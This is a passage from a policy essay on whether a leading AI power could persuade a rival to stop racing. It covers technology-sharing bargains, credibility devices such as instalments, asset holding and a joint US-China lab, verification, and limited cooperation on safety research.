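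If the leader shares its technology, the gap between the two states stays the same, so the laggard could always go back to racing. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. If the leader pays money instead, its lead grows with each discovery until the laggard can no longer compete, and then it can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. It may refuse hosted access for much the same reason, because a customer who uses a model without learning how it works also falls further behind.

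In the model, a long lead is sometimes the best way to prevent a race. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. If they bring more, the two states may avoid a race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. When it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share because it has too little to fear.

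Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Stafford and Trager give a reason to doubt this. Controls that work too well could remove the leader's motive to offer anything. Their main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers first drafted as a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. The superpowers added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology only after other countries objected, and American intelligence thought several of those countries could build a bomb within a decade. A country's ability to resume a weapons programme gave it bargaining power.

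Stafford and Trager found that a deal between the leader and the laggard sometimes survives even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because such research is expensive and may cause an accident that reveals it. In other cases, the temptation to cheat destroys the deal.

Two conditions make the bargain hard to apply to AI today. Sharing works best when transformative AI is far off, because the laggard can then expect many years of benefits. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei put the critical period between 2026 and 2030. Also, if ordinary advances in AI are too valuable, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows a deal, because both gain too much by breaking it. The bargain doesn't cover what happens after the race. The model ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the leader doesn't share that final discovery, so the laggard is left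 with the harm of having lost.

### Making a promise easier to believe

The leader could begin by sharing early, while the rival can still race. A licence to make a malaria drug, for example, keeps its value even if the next president opposes sharing. But if the rival keeps the gift whether or not it races, the gift gives it no reason to stay out later. In the worked example, suppose the leader hands over 20 of the promised 60 at the start. Racing is then worth 20 + 20 = 40 and staying out is worth 20 + 40*q*, so the trust the rival needs in the remaining promise rises from one-third to one-half. An early gift helps only if it convinces the rival that the leader means to keep its word. Small instalments work better, because each side risks only the next one. They still fail near the end, when the leader is about to gain a permanent advantage and no longer needs the rival's cooperation.

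The leader could also let others hold some of the assets that produce the benefits. If Chinese funds owned shares in American AI companies, as Bostrom's plan for global investment might allow, they would have a legal claim to part of the profits. A neutral country could host chips that China had a right to use. Breaking the promise would then be harder and more public, since the leader would have to seize property or put pressure on the host. But Western governments did something similar after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. China would expect the same treatment in a war over Taiwan, which is when it would most need the benefits.

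The other half of the bargain is that the rival stops racing, and verification would show whether it has. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since the companies that build frontier models also sell them for office work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. A halt would also require inspections, but there would be no winner that the rival had to trust to share.

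Inspectors can reveal that a country has broken a promise but can't force it to comply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the IAEA reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto action there. An inspector who found that either country had cheated could warn the other, which would then have to decide whether to resume the race. The warning would be useful only if it came early enough for the other country to catch up.

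A country leading in AI could promise to share its best model but secretly keep a better one for itself. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek, and make the merged laboratory the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The governments would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

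It would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept the equal split. If the United States had 11 units of such compute for every one of China's, in line with one estimate that Anthropic cites, it would have to give up five so that each country had six. Either government could still run a secret laboratory using what its scientists had learned in the joint one. The most serious objection is the risk to the people whom denial is supposed to protect. The Chinese Communist Party would receive a frontier model adapted to its political values and enough chips to run it on a vast scale, which is what Amodei fears most. Other countries would have no say in the laboratory and would depend on both superpowers at once.

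Cooperation limited to safety research requires much less trust. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It wanted to prevent accidents on both sides, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Even Amodei, who is sceptical of broader deals, told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

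*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of joint research, which might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets or give one side a chance to plant a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, carry less risk than shared computing infrastructure or joint model tests. For example, testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can reveal what a government knows about them.

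Safety research can also make a race more attractive by making it less dangerous. If joint research cut the chance of catastrophe in the worked example from 10 to 5 per cent, the trust needed for the rival to stay out would rise from 33 to 42 per cent. The research would still be worthwhile if the countries were going to race anyway, because it would make disaster less likely. But it would not provide medicines to Chinese patients, and it would not give Beijing a reason to accept second place.

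Joint research on AI's dangers may contribute most to a larger bargain by producing shared evidence. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments about danger were not yet nearly strong enough to make two superpowers slow down, and that a convincing demonstration might change that. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust such a demonstration from an American company that wants to restrict China's access to chips, but they would find it harder to dismiss a result their own scientists had helped produce.
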